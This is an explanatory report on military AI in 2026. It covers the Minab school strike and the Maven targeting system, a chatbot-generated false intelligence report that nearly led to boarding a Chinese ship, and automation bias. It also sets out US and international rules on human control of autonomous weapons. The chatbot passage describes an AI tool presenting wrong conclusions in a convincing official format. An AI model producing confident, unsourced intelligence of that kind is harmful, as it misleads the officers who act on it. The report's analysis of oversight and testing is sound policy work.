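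Sources also disagree about how much to blame the technology. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and others blamed humans. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who said flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings, but its headline mentions only AI.

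The outdated data is the best-supported cause, because satellite images independently show that the site had changed. A staff without AI could have made the same mistake using the same database. AI may still have contributed by letting staff prepare so many strikes that officers had less time to vet each one, or by making an old entry look like a fresh assessment. Over-reliance on AI could mean automation bias by analysts or a decision by commanders to replace human checks with software. Without the full review, outsiders cannot tell which the officials meant.

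The missing review also matters to people who are still choosing targets. The first two stages of the damage assessment were complete within a week, but by early July the Defense Intelligence Agency had not begun the usual third stage, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources said that Central Command had restricted access to what investigators learned from interviews. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and was taking time because the failures went back years. Officers could have used a warning about the database much sooner, even if that may be a good reason to delay a verdict on who was at fault.

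### Changes to Maven after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg report from September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for reviewing targets before a strike.

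The public information is probably the most valuable addition, because it can reveal mistakes in the military's records. For example, a play area visible on Google Earth is better evidence than a second reading of the same database. But Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the official databases, so an error that analysts catch in one operation could recur in another unless somebody updates the record.

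More warnings may not help either. If commanders bypassed the earlier warnings about Minab because they wanted targets quickly, they could bypass Maven's warnings for the same reason. A rule against striking any target with an unresolved warning would address this more directly, but it would also delay strikes on real military sites that the software had wrongly flagged.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

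Another error in the same war began with a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed in September 2026 that the US military had circulated an intelligence report that spring that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed US personnel were getting ready to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the interception.

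In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, whose format apparently made it look like ordinary, reliable work.

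Keating thinks this looks like a textbook case of automation bias. That may be true, but CNN's account does not establish exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or what contrary evidence was available. Defense One (2026) describes a study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School that gives the idea some support. People in the study spent less and less time checking a language model's answers and relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong.

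If the report did not show how the analyst had reached the conclusion, the officers who read it had received bad data in a convincing form. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts had always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the information comes from. Such errors would be easier to catch if reports marked which conclusions came from AI and linked them to the original evidence.

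Readers also had a reason to doubt the claim before they knew about the chatbot, because nuclear components are a very rare cargo. Suppose 1 suspicious ship in 1,000 carries them, and a tool detects 99 per cent of such cargoes but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. A flagged ship would then have only about a 9 per cent chance of carrying them. That would justify an urgent investigation because the stakes are high, but boarding a Chinese ship would need much better evidence.

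CNN's account comes from four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source said the episode "almost started a war", but that is hard to assess because nobody boarded the ship and CNN could not establish what it was carrying. The error went as far as it did partly because the military had no single standard for verifying AI-produced information. Officials still had time to check the original intelligence and recall the aircraft.

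## What military rules require of operators and designers

The US military had no single standard for verifying AI-produced intelligence when it nearly boarded the Chinese ship, but it has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Other governments have adopted their own policies or tried to negotiate common ones. Most of these texts require operators to understand a weapon and be able to stop it. Fewer mention automation bias, and few set a standard that a crew or a designer could clearly fail.

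### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, although it may find and rank them first. Patriot's automatic mode fits the first definition and its semi-automatic mode fits the second. A weapon with both kinds of mode counts as autonomous.

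The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define this phrase, but some of its other requirements are more specific.

Several of the rules concern how well people understand the system. The display must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by making clear which actions they must take and which the system will take. Such a display might have warned the tactical director whose order led to the loss of the F-18. The services must also certify that operators have had suitable training, and review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the system's limitations in realistic conditions. If this rule had existed before 2003, the Army would have struggled to justify leaving Patriot's known misclassifications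 out of its courses.

The directive also requires clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A weapon must complete engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or request operator input before continuing. This rule applies well to a drone that has drifted out of its assigned area, but it would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the battery fired promptly at an object in the airspace it was defending. Requesting input helps only if the operator has the time and information to respond.

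The directive does not mention automation bias. It requires the Pentagon to take steps to minimise "unintended bias in AI capabilities", but this means bias in the machine, whereas automation bias is a tendency of the person using it. Training in a system's limitations may reduce automation bias, but a service could provide that training without measuring whether operators catch wrong recommendations.

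The directive counts human error and faulty interaction between people and machines as failures, along with malfunctions, so the Army could not have excluded the Tornado shootdown on the grounds that the software had followed its criteria. Designers have to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. The directive explicitly rules out minimising risk by never firing, which is sensible because holding fire can also kill people. It gives no figure for acceptable risk and leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the Pentagon's research office.

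### Reviews and exemptions

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. At the second review, the reviewing officials verify that the displays, procedures and training allow appropriate human judgment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

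Supervised autonomous weapons do not need this approval if they defend bases with personnel, or crewed ships and vehicles, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Patriot and Aegis seem to qualify when they fire automatically at incoming missiles. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for testing, training and displays. The exemption is reasonable because these attacks leave people the least time to decide, but it also means that weapons of the kind that destroyed the F-18 can go without the most senior review.

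Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too, so whether a weapon is exempt can depend on what counts as selecting a target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that an operator selected. A Patriot crew in semi-automatic mode raises a related problem, because the operator who approves a shot has formally selected the target, even if the operator knows only the computer's symbol for it.

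The directive applies only to weapons, so it probably does not cover a tool like Maven when it only proposes targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning, which one analyst called a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system. This would close a gap, because in a case like the school in Minab the important mistakes happen long before a weapon is in the air.

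Outsiders can't easily check whether the Pentagon follows its own policy. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review as of 2019. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The 2026 defence act now requires the Pentagon to report waivers to congressional committees, with the reason for each and how long it should last (AI Law Wiki, *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*). The committees will learn from these reports when officials have skipped a review, but not how thorough the other reviews were.

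### Automation bias in international texts

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy addresses automation bias. The United States led the drafting, and dozens of countries have endorsed the declaration since 2023, but it is not legally binding. Under provision G, countries should train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its capabilities and limitations, make judgments that suit the context, and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Another provision calls for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

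Provision G is broader than the US directive because it covers military AI in general. It would apply to a planner using Maven and the commander who approves the planner's targets, as well as to a missile crew. But it deals with only one of the two errors, automation bias. A country could train its crews to reject so much advice that they let real missiles through, and still claim to have complied by reducing that bias.

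Governments have also spent about a decade discussing autonomous weapons in a United Nations expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's draft text includes training for operators and measures to reduce automation bias. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. It was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. But according to Just Security, the talks had still not met their main goals in July, partly because countries disagreed about how to define these weapons.

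National policies emphasise different duties. The United Kingdom's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It also requires designers to include ways for the relevant people to understand an AI system and its outputs.

China's 2022 paper for the UN group puts more weight on the ability to stop a weapon. It would prohibit lethal weapons that operate without human control throughout their task, attack indiscriminately, can evolve beyond human expectations and cannot be stopped once they have started. A weapon apparently needs all four features to be banned, so a working stop control would exempt it. This is a very low standard. Patriot would meet it because its crew can abort a missile in flight, yet nobody stopped the missile that hit the F-18.

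### Judgment, positive control and meaningful control

Many campaigners and governments want a treaty to require "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. Article 36 broke it down into several elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about how it works, the context and the intended result. People should be able to act and intervene in time, and somebody should be accountable for the outcome.

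The US phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", differs from "meaningful human control" in two main ways. "Judgment" can take place before an attack, such as when a commander decides where and when to turn on automatic mode, while "control" suggests continuing influence over what the weapon does. "Appropriate" also allows the amount of judgment to vary, in some cases to very little, while "meaningful" implies a minimum. The difference is smaller in practice because neither phrase has an agreed definition. The UN group's draft combines them by asking for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This may help countries agree on a text, but it does not settle what the text requires.

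Air-defence commanders had long insisted on "positive human control", but Hawley saw that nobody had properly defined it, so units often met the requirement by putting a "warm body" at the console. A soldier who knows too little to question the machine satisfies a rule that somebody must approve each shot, but adds very little protection. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI targeting, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

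Bode and Watts argue that decades of air-defence practice have lowered the standard of control that governments accept. In their view, militaries used these systems for so long, without much public debate, that they came to treat a minimal human role as normal, and new weapons can then meet the same low standard. The US exemption for supervised defensive weapons gives this some support, because it treats the usual arrangement in air defence as a reason for less review. But officials may have chosen the exemption because they thought automatic fire was right for missile attacks, not because their standards had slipped. The catalogue behind the claim describes what the machines can do, so it cannot show why officials accepted them.

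The opposing view is that no single level of control would suit every weapon. In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the United States said its wording was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment changes with the environment. The saturation attack in which an operator could approve only 6 of 12 necessary shots is a strong example. A treaty that required separate approval for every shot would make that defence fail, and could cause more deaths than it prevented.

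*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) also distinguishes between environments. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised fire at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions, but he opposes letting it make lethal decisions in close combat on the ground. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open sea or in structured airspace, where he considers targets easy to tell apart. The 2003 shootdowns cast doubt on this last claim, because Patriot mistook friendly jets for missiles in the kind of environment he considers easier.

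Flexible wording is reasonable if somebody decides what it means for each weapon. For a missile defence battery, it might mean a three-minute authorisation to fire at ballistic missiles, with separate approval for anything else. If nobody writes this down, operators have no standard to train for, and an inquiry can decide afterwards that their judgment was not appropriate.

### Faster adoption in 2026

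The Trump administration has reopened the US policy while pressing the military to adopt AI faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell on 3 September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

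The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for giving national security staff the most advanced models without delay. It also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Officials had 120 days to develop training that covers AI's limitations and to submit standard methods for testing AI.

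Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes the memorandum as part of a more careful approach, whereas EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes its safeguards as lip service. The text offers some support for both readings. Which is right will depend mainly on what the Pentagon removes from the directive and how strictly it tests new systems.

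Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that 90 days was long enough to work out how changes might endanger US troops. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and tools that recommend targets. He also warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident, and that a host country could then restrict US access to its bases or airspace.

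Officials have also described the existing directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such requirement, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, needs no further human input. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had corrected the same mistake before the 2023 revision. The official may have been describing current practice, which commanders can change much more easily than a written rule.

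A Senate committee's defence bill would write a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. A law would stop a defence secretary from dropping the "human judgment" wording, but it would be as vague as the directive unless Congress also defined that wording. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include such limits in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

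Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. It would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

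The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers, and it includes no comparable goal for operators' judgment. However, the memo directs the services to create career fields for robotics. Soldiers who stayed in such a career could develop the expertise that Patriot crews lacked because the Army kept moving them to other jobs.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon is also trying to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. Faster approval could save lives if troops are facing drones without a good defence. But friendly aircraft will be flying in the same airspace, and a shorter process could leave less time to discover which of them the weapons misidentify.

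### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most public argument about these limits was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon rejected those conditions on 27 February and later labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. The Arms Control Association calls the Pentagon's actions against the company coercive and unprecedented.

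Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not rule out such weapons permanently. Pentagon officials worried that troops might depend on a model and then find, in an emergency, that its maker would not let them use it. They also thought that the law and the military's own policies, not a supplier's preferences, should determine how the military used AI. NSPM-11 later adopted the Pentagon's position by requiring that no company be able to disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on.

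Anthropic's condition was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows fully autonomous weapons after a senior review. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) takes the Pentagon's decision as a clear sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That doesn't follow from the dispute alone, since the Pentagon could reject a supplier's conditions and still apply strict ones of its own. The argument would be easier to settle if the Pentagon published how reliable a model must be before it may select targets. Amodei's claim was about reliability, and tests could show whether a model met that standard.

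### Which duties can be tested

Testers can check some of the duties in these texts much more easily than others.

| Duty | A possible test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Let operators deactivate the system | Operators try to stop it repeatedly, including under jamming | Whether they will realise in time that they should |
| End an engagement outside set limits | Testers move the target out of the area or let time run out | Whether the limits were sensible |
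| Make the display understandable | Operators predict what the system will do next | How they would perform when tired or afraid |
| Understand the system's limitations | Operators predict which unfamiliar tracks it will get wrong | Failures that nobody has discovered |
| Reduce automation bias | Crews receive wrong recommendations among correct ones | How crews behave when errors are very rare |
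| Exercise appropriate judgment | None until somebody defines "appropriate" | Which risks are acceptable |

Stop controls are the simplest to test, because testers can repeat the trial hundreds of times and count the failures. But a good record is strong evidence of reliability only in conditions like those the testers tried, as was true of Patriot's tests before the 2003 invasion.

A test for automation bias has to measure both wrongly allowed and wrongly stopped engagements. If a rule only required crews to stop at least 80 per cent of engagements against false tracks, a crew that stopped every engagement would pass. The rule would also need to require crews to allow a minimum share of engagements against real missiles, for example 95 per cent, and to set a time limit that matches the weapon. The right figures depend on how bad each mistake would be, so a commander or a government has to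 choose them before testing can start.

No test of this kind can determine who is responsible. A law can make a commander legally responsible for every attack by an autonomous weapon, which may encourage commanders to ask harder questions before turning one on. But the commander can then be responsible for a shot that nobody at the console had the time or information to prevent.
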